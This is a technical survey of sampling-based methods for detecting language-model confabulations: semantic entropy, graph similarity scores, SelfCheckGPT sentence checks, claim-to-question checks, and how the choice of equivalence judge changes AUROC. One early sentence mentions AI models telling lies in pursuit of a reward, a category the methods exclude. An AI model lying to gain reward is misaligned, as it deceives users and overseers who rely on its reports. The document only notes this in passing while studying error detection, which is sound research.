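Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. All date from 2023, so the results are a record of what worked then. There were five datasets, and the researchers took 400 test questions from each:

- TriviaQA has trivia questions.
- SQuAD has general-knowledge questions written about Wikipedia passages.
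- BioASQ covers the life sciences.
- NQ-Open consists of real Google searches.
- SVAMP has primary-school maths problems.

The researchers withheld any passages that came with the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The test therefore mostly measured recall from training, which suits the method. For each question, they asked for a one-sentence answer, drew ten samples at temperature 1, and had GPT-3.5 judge which samples meant the same thing. GPT-4 then graded a separate low-temperature answer against the reference answer.

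They compared semantic entropy with three other methods. "Naive entropy" uses the probabilities of the sampled sentences without grouping them. P(True) shows the model its own samples and a proposed answer, and takes the probability it assigns to "True". The prompt includes up to 20 solved examples. "Embedding regression" trains a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer is correct. These are the mean AUROCs over the 30 pairs of model and dataset:

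| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

The gap of about 0.10 between semantic and naive entropy is the best measure here of what grouping by meaning adds, since both start from the same samples. Semantic entropy also scored consistently, between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. For a black-box model, it matters more that the discrete form beat the same three baselines, because all three need probabilities or internal states. But P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models.

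They also measured accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain questions. Their "rejection accuracy at 80%" is the accuracy on the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, which equals 1 minus the selective risk at 80% coverage. They summarised accuracy across all cut-offs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). Semantic entropy and its discrete form also outperformed the baselines on this measure. AURAC is hard to compare between models because it rises with the model's overall accuracy. A model that gets 70% right scores about 0.70 even if it rejects questions at random.

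### How many errors are confabulations?

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, the wrong answers that change with the random seed. They exclude misconceptions learned in training, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. In a 2024 University of Oxford announcement, Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures of AI are confident and systematic.

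Defined this way, a confabulation is almost bound to have high entropy, because both depend on how much the answer varies between samples. The experiments are more informative about how many errors are confabulations. The datasets don't label errors by cause, so Farquhar and colleagues scored their method against all wrong answers and describe the results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, because embedding regression can in theory learn to detect any kind of error and still did worse. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because embedding regression had only 400 training examples per dataset and may simply have been a poor detector.

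The AUROC gives a rough bound of its own. Let $q$ be the share of wrong answers that are not confabulations, and suppose that entropy is no better than a coin toss at telling these from correct answers. Even if it ranked every confabulation perfectly, the AUROC could not exceed

$$(1-q)\times 1+q\times\tfrac{1}{2}=1-\tfrac{q}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.79 then means $q$ is at most 0.42, so at least 58% of the errors were confabulations. But the coin-toss assumption may be wrong. If a model's learned misconceptions vary more from sample to sample than the facts it knows well, entropy will detect some of them too, and the share of confabulations could be below 58%.

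## How can one answer be checked against other samples?

Grouping by meaning works best for answers that make a single statement. Two samples join the same cluster only if each entails the other, so two paragraphs match only if all their facts agree. If two biographies give the same ten kinds of detail, and each detail has a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten agree only 35% of the time. Real samples also differ in which details they include, so almost every paragraph ends up in its own cluster. Ten samples in ten separate clusters have a discrete semantic entropy of 2.30 nats, whether the biographies are mostly accurate or entirely made up.

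Sampled answers can split into more clusters as they get longer, even when they are much shorter than a paragraph. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) sampled answers to SQuAD questions from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of clusters. The model's answers averaged about four words across the study's five datasets. The correlation does not prove that length causes the splitting, because a model may also write more when it is unsure. Whatever the cause, once nearly every sample has its own cluster, entropy can no longer distinguish one question from another.

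One remedy is to measure how similar the samples are without sorting them into clusters. Another, better suited to paragraph-length answers, is to split one answer into sentences or claims and check each against the other samples.

### Comparing samples without clusters

*Generating with Confidence* uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that one answer entails another, in both directions, and takes the average as the similarity $w_{jk}$ of answers $j$ and $k$. The confidence in an answer is its average similarity to all $m$ samples, including itself. The uncertainty about the question is 1 minus the average confidence:

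$$C_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}w_{jk}, \qquad U=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}C_j.$$

This is the degree score, named after the sum of the links at a graph node. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate clusters, $C_j$ is the share of samples that agree with answer $j$. For example, if nine samples give 1912 and one gives 1913, the uncertainty about the question is 0.18 whichever answer the system shows, but the confidence is 0.9 for 1912 and 0.1 for 1913. A system that has already chosen its answer should therefore use $C_j$.

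Partial similarity can favour vague answers, however. One example question in *Generating with Confidence* is which city Zeus was the patron god of, with "Olympia", "Greece" and "Corinth" among the possible answers. Either city implies Greece, but Greece implies neither city, so a good NLI model would give each city a similarity of about 0.5 to "Greece". If the two cities have a similarity of 0 to each other, each gets a confidence of 0.5, while "Greece" gets 0.67 even though it is not a city.

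A second score is the fractional count of meanings. Put the similarities in a matrix $W$ and its row sums on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian $L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}$, the score is

$$U_{\text{EigV}}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k).$$

For two answers with similarity $w$, the score is $2/(1+w)$. It is 1 if the answers mean the same thing, 1.33 if their similarity is 0.5, and 2 if they have nothing in common. A third score, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix to place the answers as points in space, then measures how far they lie from their centre.

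The three scores performed similarly on short-answer questions with models from 2023 and earlier. With LLaMA on TriviaQA, the area under the rejection accuracy curve was 0.85 for the degree score and 0.79 for the number of meanings. Random rejection would have given 0.61 and perfect ranking 0.87. Keeping only the half of questions with the best degree scores raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

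The choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice among the three scores. Measuring entailment worked better than measuring the absence of contradiction. When a model was asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, its samples gave different causes: "a large flock of birds", fleas, returning soldiers and the start of the farming season. These answers do not contradict one another, so the contradiction-based score wrongly indicated low uncertainty, while the entailment-based score indicated high uncertainty.

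Graph scores are still in use. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes them from 20 responses and combines them with semantic entropy into one confidence score, since all of these can be computed from the same responses.

Nguyen and colleagues' alternative is semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, which gives more weight to each answer's closest matches:

$$s_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{f(a_i,a_j)/\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{SNNE}=-\frac{\ln s_1+\ln s_2+\dots+\ln s_n}{n}.$$

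Here $f$ is the similarity of two answers, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. By default, $\tau$ is 1 and $f$ is ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in words and their order. If ten answers all fall into different clusters, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 nats however similar they are. SNNE is about −3.12 if every pair has a similarity of 0.8 and −2.54 if every pair has 0.1. A higher SNNE means more uncertainty, even when the values are negative.

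Across five question-answering datasets, SNNE had a mean AUROC of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.79 for discrete semantic entropy. For the other five models, the gain was between 0.01 and 0.04. On SQuAD with Llama-3.1-8B, SNNE beat semantic entropy by 0.07. The difference was largest on questions with many clusters, as expected if clustering was the problem.

The nearest-neighbour weighting may not explain the gain. With a large $\tau$, the formula ranks questions almost exactly by average similarity, yet the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B barely changed, from 0.832 at $\tau=1$ to 0.830 at $\tau=100$. It is therefore unclear why a baseline that averages word overlap reached only 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues also tested one-sentence summaries and translations, but not paragraphs.

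### Scoring a paragraph sentence by sentence

A single similarity score for two paragraphs does not show which statements they disagree on. SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues' method, therefore takes one answer as the main response, draws $N$ more samples for the same prompt, and gives each sentence of the main response an inconsistency score. Manakul and colleagues tested five ways of comparing a sentence with a sample:

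- BERTScore, a measure of similarity based on a language model's representations of words, finds the closest sentence in each sample. The inconsistency score is 1 minus the average similarity.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second model answers them once from the main response and once from each sample, and the score rises with the number of mismatches.
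- The n-gram variant builds a simple language model from the words in the samples and the main response. Its best version scores a sentence by its least common word.
- The NLI variant estimates whether each sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompt variant shows a language model one sample and one sentence and asks, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?"

The NLI variant ignores the probability of a neutral verdict. If $p_c$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities of contradiction and entailment for sample $n$, the sentence's score is

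$$S_{\text{NLI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{p_c^{(n)}}{p_e^{(n)}+p_c^{(n)}}.$$

The prompt variant's score is also an average, counting each "Yes" as 0, each "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5. In both variants, a score of 0 means that the samples support the sentence and 1 means that they do not.

Suppose the main response says of some scientist, "She studied chemistry at the University of Leeds." Here is the sentence checked against five invented samples:

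| What the sample says about her studies | Prompt score | NLI score |
|---|---|---|
| A chemistry degree from Leeds | 0 | 0.02 |
| Graduated from Leeds in chemistry | 0 | 0.03 |
| Studied physics at Leeds | 1 | 0.97 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.40 |
| Studied chemistry at Manchester | 1 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A system with a cut-off of 0.5 would drop the sentence under the prompt variant and keep it under the NLI variant. The difference comes from the fourth sample, which does not mention her studies. The prompt variant scores a sample that omits a detail the same as one that contradicts it, so a true detail that other samples rarely include gets a bad score. The NLI score of 0.40 comes from probabilities of 95% neutral, 3% entailment and 2% contradiction. With 1% entailment and 4% contradiction, the score would have been 0.80, although the probability of neutral would still have been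 95%.

The sentence also makes two claims, and more samples support each claim than support both together. Chemistry appears in three of the five samples, and Leeds also appears in three, so each claim alone would have a prompt score of 0.4. Longer sentences tend to score worse for this reason. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can mix true and false information, and point to later work that splits text into single facts.

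### How well the sentence checks worked on biographies

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, nearly all biographies, with 1,908 sentences in total. They chose subjects from the longest articles in a Wikipedia dataset to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators still marked 39.9% of the sentences as major inaccuracies, 33.1% as minor inaccuracies and 27.0% as accurate. GPT-3 generated each passage at temperature 0 and the 20 samples for checking it at temperature 1.

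Manakul and colleagues report how well the method finds wrong sentences as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the method flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Flagging at random gives an area equal to the share of wrong sentences, which is 73% here.

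| Method | Finding wrong sentences (%) | Finding correct sentences (%) | Finding major errors, excluding wholly invented passages (%) | Correlation with human passage scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 40.1 | 0.61 |
| Least common word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
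| NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 | 53.2 | 0.78 |

The prompt variant did best throughout, and it and the NLI variant both beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. The crude word count also did well, perhaps because many errors in a biography are names, dates and places that appear in only one sample.

For a system that decides which sentences to show, the figures for finding correct sentences matter most. The prompt variant's 67.1% is far above chance, but on average across recall levels, about a third of the sentences it ranks as correct are wrong. Mixed passages are also harder. When Manakul and colleagues removed passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, the score for finding major errors was only 53.2%, so part of the method's success comes from recognising passages that are wrong throughout.

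Replacing the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the prompt variant's score for finding correct sentences to 73.1% and its correlation with the human passage scores to 0.86. When a reliable source exists, it is a better check than the model's other samples.

The prompt variant needs one judgement for each pair of sentence and sample, which came to 38,160 for this dataset. These cost about $20 with ChatGPT as the judge and $200 with GPT-3, at the prices of the time. With four samples per passage instead of 20, the correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

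### Newer judges and mathematics

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on the same biographies. GPT-4o raised the score for finding correct sentences to 74.1%, or 75.0% when it reasoned before answering. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, reached 70.7%. The correlation with human passage scores barely changed, at 0.77 for GPT-4o. GPT-3 wrote the passages, so these results show how much a better judge helps but not how well the method catches newer models' errors.

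They also built a test from 998 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked one against the other four. They compared whole solutions because mathematical text is hard to split into sentences. By their labels, 861 of the 998 checked solutions were wrong, including 38 with the right final answer but flawed reasoning.

| Judge | Finding wrong solutions (%) | Finding correct solutions (%) |
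|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.3 | 13.7 |
| NLI model (DeBERTa) | 87.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.9 | 24.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.7 | 57.0 |

Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the methods are good at detecting incorrect solutions but struggle to confirm correct ones. Much of that contrast arises because few solutions were correct, so even a random score would look good at finding wrong solutions and bad at finding correct ones. Compared with chance, the NLI model was almost useless at both tasks, while GPT-3.5 did well at both. It is unclear why GPT-3.5 did so much better than GPT-4o.

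The test also leaves out the simpler check of ignoring the reasoning and counting votes for the final number. Vote share ranked answers to AIME problems well in Del and colleagues' study. The two results are not directly comparable, but comparing long solutions seems a poor choice when the final answers are easy to match.

### Turning claims back into questions

A claim taken out of a biography can be hard to compare with other biographies that may not mention it. Farquhar and colleagues first considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it, but the new sentences often changed the subject, describing the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. They therefore asked the model about each claim directly:

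1. A language model splits the paragraph into factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. An NLI model clusters the three answers together with the original claim, and the software computes discrete semantic entropy for each question.
5. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions.

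For the claim about Leeds, one question might be "Which university did she attend?" If the answers are Leeds, Leeds and Manchester, the original claim joins the Leeds cluster, so that cluster has three items and the Manchester cluster has one. The entropy is 0.56 nats. Another question might ask for her subject, and if all three answers are chemistry, the entropy is 0. The average over the two questions is 0.28 nats.

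Farquhar and colleagues name question generation as the main source of errors, and they found that some questions missed obvious aspects of a claim. If only one of the six questions covers a false detail, even the maximum entropy of 1.39 on that question adds only 0.23 to the average, which can stay low when the other five entropies are low.

Entropy also ignores which item is the original claim. Suppose all three new answers are "Manchester". They all contradict the claim, but the split is again three to one, with an entropy of 0.56. If the new answers are Leeds, Manchester and York instead, one of them supports the claim, yet the entropy is higher, at 1.04. A system could avoid this by also measuring how many new answers support the claim, as SelfCheckGPT does for sentences.

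Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on short biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. The first was simply to ask GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The second was a version of P(True) that used the share of "yes" replies over ten attempts instead of a token probability.

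With only 21 people, the result is preliminary. The procedure also requires many model calls. It takes 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography with seven claims, plus the calls that extract claims and write questions.

### Dropping claims or withholding the whole text

A system that scores each claim can delete the doubtful ones and show the rest. Coverage is then the share of claims it keeps, and selective risk is the share of kept claims that are wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' test, 45 of the 150 claims (30%) were false. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy when the system kept more than 80% of the claims, and P(True) was slightly more accurate when it kept fewer. No method could have removed all the errors at 80% coverage, because deleting 30 claims would leave at least 15 false ones among the remaining 120, a selective risk of 12.5%.

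Deleting text can also damage what remains. If a system removes "She moved to Leeds in 1962" but keeps "She met her husband there", the word "there" no longer refers to anything or appears to refer to a different place. Removing a qualification can make a true statement misleading. A system can reduce these risks by rewriting the text from the remaining claims, but it then has to check the new text too.

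The alternative is to combine the scores and withhold the whole text if the result is too high. Manakul and colleagues average the sentence scores to get a score for the passage. Consider two invented passages of five sentences each:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence scores | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.25 |
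| Withhold if the average exceeds 0.22 | Shown | Withheld |
| Withhold if the maximum exceeds 0.50 | Withheld | Shown |
| Delete sentences above 0.50 | Loses one sentence | Shown in full |

The average sentence score suits a reader who wants a text that is mostly right. The maximum is safer for a drug leaflet, where one wrong dose could do serious harm, but it tends to rise with the number of sentences, so a system with a fixed cut-off will withhold long texts more often. Manakul and colleagues' 0.78 correlation is between average scores and average human labels, so it does not show how well the method finds passages without any errors.

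With a calibrated probability for each claim, a system could estimate the chance that the whole text is correct. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being true and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Raw support scores can't be used this way because they are not calibrated. Errors in a biography are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that confuses two people may get most of the details wrong.

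Both rules so far judge one particular text. To decide whether the model should write about a subject at all, a system can compare every sample with every other. According to *LUQ* (2024), SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant compares only the main response with the samples. LUQ, a method for long texts, instead averages entailment scores over pairs of samples. Agnimo and colleagues describe it as giving low uncertainty when average entailment is high.

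*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) also compared all pairs, but split each of five samples into claims and measured how much the sets of claims overlapped. This method had an AUROC of 0.638, below the 0.688 from asking the model to evaluate its own answer. The models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones. Overlap also falls when two accurate samples include different facts, so a system that relies on it may withhold a text with no errors.

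## How much does the judge of sameness change the result?

Any score that groups or compares samples relies on an equivalence judge, the rule or model that decides whether two samples give the same answer. This differs from a grader, which decides whether an answer is correct. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as its grader.

An equivalence judge can split answers that mean the same thing, or merge answers that do not. Here are the ten answers about the 1904 Olympics under five different judges:

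| Judge | Cluster sizes | Vote share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares raw strings | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 | 1.70 |
| Keeps "St. Louis, Missouri" apart because it is more specific | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.47 |
| Accepts every way of writing St. Louis | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.09 |
| Also merges Chicago with St. Louis | 8, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Merges all the cities | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Suppose the system answers only if the entropy is at most 1.2. It names the right city with the judge in the third row but abstains with the stricter judge in the second row, although the model's answers are the same. Wrong splits therefore cause needless abstention. Wrong merges hide uncertainty, which can lead the system to answer when it should abstain. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it should abstain on this question, but merging Chicago with St. Louis would lower the entropy enough for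 it to answer.

A wrong merge also makes it unclear which answer to show. Two of the eight answers in the merged cluster are Chicago, so a system that shows a random member of its largest cluster would name the wrong city a quarter of the time. It could show the most common wording instead, which works here because St. Louis has a clear lead.

Some mistakes change the entropy much more than others. If the judge breaks up a cluster that holds a share $p$ of the samples, and the two parts contain fractions $q$ and $1-q$ of that cluster, the entropy rises by

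$$\Delta H=p\,\bigl[-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)\bigr].$$

Wrongly merging two groups of answers lowers the entropy by the same amount that splitting the merged group would raise it. Mistakes about the most common answers change the entropy most. Splitting off "St. Louis, Missouri" adds 0.38 nats and merging Chicago with St. Louis removes 0.45, but merging Paris with London would remove only 0.14.

Entropy can still rank questions well when the judge makes many mistakes. If the judge separates equivalent answers about equally often on every question, entropy rises by a similar amount on all of them, and a higher threshold corrects for it. AUROC falls when the mistakes are uneven. For example, if the judge often separates equivalent dates but rarely separates equivalent names, the model seems less certain about dates than it is.

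### What each kind of judge gets wrong

| Judge | Typical wrong merges | Typical wrong splits | Work for $n$ samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised strings | Few, unless the rules delete too much | Other spellings, full sentences | $n$ clean-ups |
| Word overlap | Sentences that differ in one key word | A short and a long version of one answer | Up to $n(n-1)/2$ cheap comparisons |
| Embeddings with a cut-off | Contradictory answers on the same topic | Paraphrases, if the cut-off is high | $n$ model runs, then cheap comparisons |
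| NLI model, both directions | Misread pairs | Answers that differ in length or detail | Up to $n(n-1)$ model runs |
| Prompted language model | Different levels of detail, if the prompt allows them | The same, if the prompt demands strict entailment | Up to $n(n-1)$ model calls |

Word overlap is a poor way to judge whether full sentences agree. On ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.83 against "The capital of France is Madrid" but only 0.29 against "Paris". Any cut-off that merges the two Paris answers would therefore also merge the Paris and Madrid sentences. Word overlap can also separate different spellings of the same name. A cut-off of 0.6 would join "St. Louis" to "St. Louis, Missouri", which score 0.80, but leave out "Saint Louis", which scores 0.50 against the shorter form. The Olympic answers would then have an entropy of 1.36.

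An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The lists are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and the judge merges answers whose similarity reaches a cut-off. Hoche and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs, each containing a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed. The answers in each pair contradicted each other, but a general-purpose embedding model gave them an average similarity of 0.91 because they shared a topic and nearly all their words.

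Raising the cut-off would separate more of these pairs, but also paraphrases. *SINdex* (2025), which clusters embeddings of sampled answers, reports that AUROC on TriviaQA fell when the cut-off was above 0.95. The best value depends on the embedding model, so developers have to find it by experiment. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, tunes the cut-off automatically to maximise AUROC, which requires a set of questions with known answers.

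Embeddings are convenient when the answers are not in English. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked four open models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. To compute semantic entropy, they embedded the answers with LaBSE, a multilingual model, and merged those with similarity above 0.75. They chose this cut-off after native speakers evaluated the groupings.

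Their factual questions asked for a capital, a country or an official language, so the answers were mostly short names. Contradictory answers therefore had no shared sentence to raise their similarity, unlike those in Hoche and colleagues' test. When the language changed from English to one with less training data, the performance of their three detectors often fell much less than the models' accuracy. This does not isolate the judge's effect, because one detector used the model's internal states and another compared words.

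NLI models tend to make the opposite mistake and treat answers that agree as different. Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers with much longer ones, such as "It is Paris." with "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average NLI score was only 0.29, and it was 0.27 when they paired a full sentence with the bare name from the dataset. A model that sometimes answers in a word and sometimes in a sentence could therefore look uncertain when it is not.

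When the judge is a prompted language model, its instructions determine how strict it is. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers, and asked whether the first answer entailed, contradicted or was neutral towards the second. *VISTA* used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and told it to ignore differences in wording or detail and compare only the core claims. The first prompt could treat "St. Louis, Missouri" and "St. Louis" as different answers, while the second should treat them as the same. The second might also treat a year and an exact date as the same, even when the question asked for the exact date.

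Judging each pair in both directions takes up to 90 runs for ten samples and 380 for 20. The usual procedure compares each new sample with one member of each cluster, which takes $n-1$ comparisons if all the samples agree and $n(n-1)/2$ if they all differ. The system therefore needs the most comparisons on the questions where it is most likely to abstain.

The time and expense of judging depend on which judge is used. Kuhn and colleagues say that their NLI model compared two answers in much less time than the main model needed to generate a single token. With 20 samples, Hoche and colleagues measured 1.18 seconds per question for NLI clustering and 0.03 seconds for their embedding-based judge, excluding the time to generate the answers. Expense matters more when the judge is a prompted model on a paid API, because judging ten answers could take nine times as many calls as generating them.

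### Clusters that depend on the order of the samples

The usual procedure assumes that sameness is transitive, but this can fail for dates. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) describes a matching rule that treats a missing month or day as a wildcard, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, even though those two dates don't match each other.

Suppose that ten samples contain "1 January 2000" four times, "2 February 2000" four times and "2000" twice. The result depends on the rule and sometimes on the order:

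| Rule | Order | Cluster sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard, compare with each cluster's first member | "2000" comes first | 10 | 0 |
| Wildcard, compare with each cluster's first member | A full date comes first | 6, 4 | 0.67 |
| Wildcard, join every chain of matches | Any | 10 | 0 |
| Two-way entailment | Any | 4, 4, 2 | 1.05 |

If the order is random, "2000" comes first one time in five. The entropy is then 0, which indicates perfect agreement, even though eight of the samples are evenly split between two dates. Grouping all answers linked by a chain of matches makes the order irrelevant, but here it gives this wrong result every time. Two-way entailment keeps the dates apart but counts "2000" as a third answer.

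One-way entailment has the same weakness as the wildcard rule. Farquhar and colleagues used a version of it for biographies, merging two answers if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They loosened the rule because DeBERTa missed more true entailments than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The looser rule is also useful for comparing a full claim with a brief answer. "She studied chemistry at the University of Leeds" entails that she attended Leeds, but not the other way round, so a two-way test could separate them.

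Loosening the entailment rule from two-way to one-way does not always help. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) reports that two-way entailment did not work on models' free-form responses in preliminary tests. The one-way version still put the example responses in separate clusters.

A system can also avoid the order problem by not forming clusters. Chejarla compares each further answer only with the answer the system intends to show, so whether the further answers match one another doesn't matter. Applied to the ten dates, this would give "2000" the support of all ten samples and "1 January 2000" the support of six, whatever order they come in. That is sensible for "2000", since every sample supports the year. But two of the six samples counted for "1 January 2000" give no day, and Chejarla notes that the wildcard rule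 discards precision in this way.

The right level of detail depends on the question. A year was probably enough for Farquhar and colleagues' question about BSkyB, so there was no need to separate "1998" from the exact date. For a filing deadline, the day matters, and a judge that treats all dates in the same month as equivalent would hide a serious disagreement.

A judge needs to take the question into account. When Hoche and colleagues retrained their judge without showing it the question, the mean AUROC of the score they tested fell from 0.759 to 0.742. The drop was small, but it occurred in all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

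### How well do judges agree with people?

Kuhn and colleagues checked their NLI model against 300 hand-labelled cases each from TriviaQA and CoQA. It correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing in 92.7% of the TriviaQA cases and 95.5% of the CoQA cases (95.3% in their appendix). In a further check of 100 judgements at temperature 1.5, its accuracy was only 61%. Many answers at that temperature were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, so it was hard to judge whether they meant the same thing.

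A judge that is 92.7% accurate can still make mistakes on most questions. Sorting the Olympic answers took 13 comparisons, so such a judge would make about one mistake on average. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all 13 right only 37% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because the same few wordings recur and a judge tends to repeat its verdict on them.

Accuracy also combines wrong merges and wrong splits, which have opposite effects. The samples on CoQA had fewer than two meanings on average, so a judge that called every pair the same could have scored well there. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) guards against this by comparing judges with a human annotator's groupings separately for questions where the annotator found one meaning and those where the annotator found several. A judge that merges everything would be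 perfect on the one-meaning questions but fail on the others.

Farquhar and colleagues chose different judges for two tasks after considering DeBERTa and prompted models, including LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For one-sentence answers, they used GPT-3.5, because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of wrong answers. For the biographies, they used DeBERTa, which gave a higher AUROC on their training data.

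Chejarla audited 200 pairs of answers that a small NLI model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The audit didn't measure how often the model split answers that agreed, so it can't show whether the model was too strict or too lax overall.

### What happens to AUROC when the judge changes?

A more sophisticated judge can make the results worse. Chejarla sampled eight open models for short answers to TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions. The original judge ignored capitals, punctuation and articles, and otherwise required an exact match. Replacing it with the small NLI model lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement by 1.1 to 2.6 points (a point is 0.01). Short answers probably left few paraphrases for the NLI model to merge correctly, while its wrong merges hid real disagreement. Chejarla did not test whether the wrong merges caused the drop.

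In *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026), which tested questions about images, the choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of uncertainty score. Replacing DeBERTa-small with a judge based on Qwen-7B, a much larger general language model, raised the AUROC of the paper's own score by 2.2 points on one dataset and 1.0 on another. Replacing semantic entropy with the paper's score, while keeping DeBERTa-small as the judge, raised AUROC by 1.7 and 1.1 points.

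*SePer* (2025), which measures how useful retrieved documents are to a model, found that the choice of judge mattered less. It tried five versions of DeBERTa, from 86 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and their scores were highly correlated. This is a good reason to use the small version if the large one is too slow, but it is weaker evidence that the judges are accurate, because all five learned entailment from the same dataset and could share the same mistakes.

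Embeddings can judge sameness well despite their trouble with contradictions. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces DeBERTa's pairwise comparisons with clusters of embeddings, and reports results competitive with the NLI version, and often stronger, across 20 combinations of model and dataset. The clustering algorithm also matters. *SINdex* tried three algorithms on the same model and dataset and got AUROCs of 0.726, 0.796 and 0.814.

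By far the largest effect comes from Hoche and colleagues, who trained a judge for the task. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model mark each one as correct or incorrect. They then trained an embedding model to place two correct answers to a question close together, and a correct and an incorrect answer further apart. The judge merges answers with a similarity above 0.5. Substituting it for the NLI model raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.116, but the gain varied greatly between datasets:

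| Dataset | Semantic entropy, NLI judge | Semantic entropy, trained judge | Kernel language entropy, NLI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.666 | 0.675 |
| OKVQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.678 |
| VizWiz (images) | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.690 |
| HotpotQA | 0.674 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| TriviaQA | 0.577 | 0.840 | 0.747 |
| WebQuestions | 0.488 | 0.719 | 0.555 |

Most of the gain comes from TriviaQA and WebQuestions; it averages 0.05 on the other four datasets. The NLI judge's results on those first two are unusually low, with an AUROC on WebQuestions slightly worse than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.790 on other models with GPT-3.5 as the judge, which suggests that semantic entropy can do much better than this without a specially trained judge. The size of the gain may therefore be due as much to a weak baseline as to the new judge.

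Hoche and colleagues conclude that the judge is the limiting factor and that the score matters less, but their results only partly support this. Kernel language entropy, in the last column, also uses an NLI model, but it works with graded similarities instead of sorting the answers into clusters. On TriviaQA, this change alone raised the AUROC from 0.577 to 0.747, so the yes-or-no clustering had discarded useful information from the NLI model's output. With the trained judge, the same change added much less, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.855. A graded score can therefore partly compensate for an imperfect judge.

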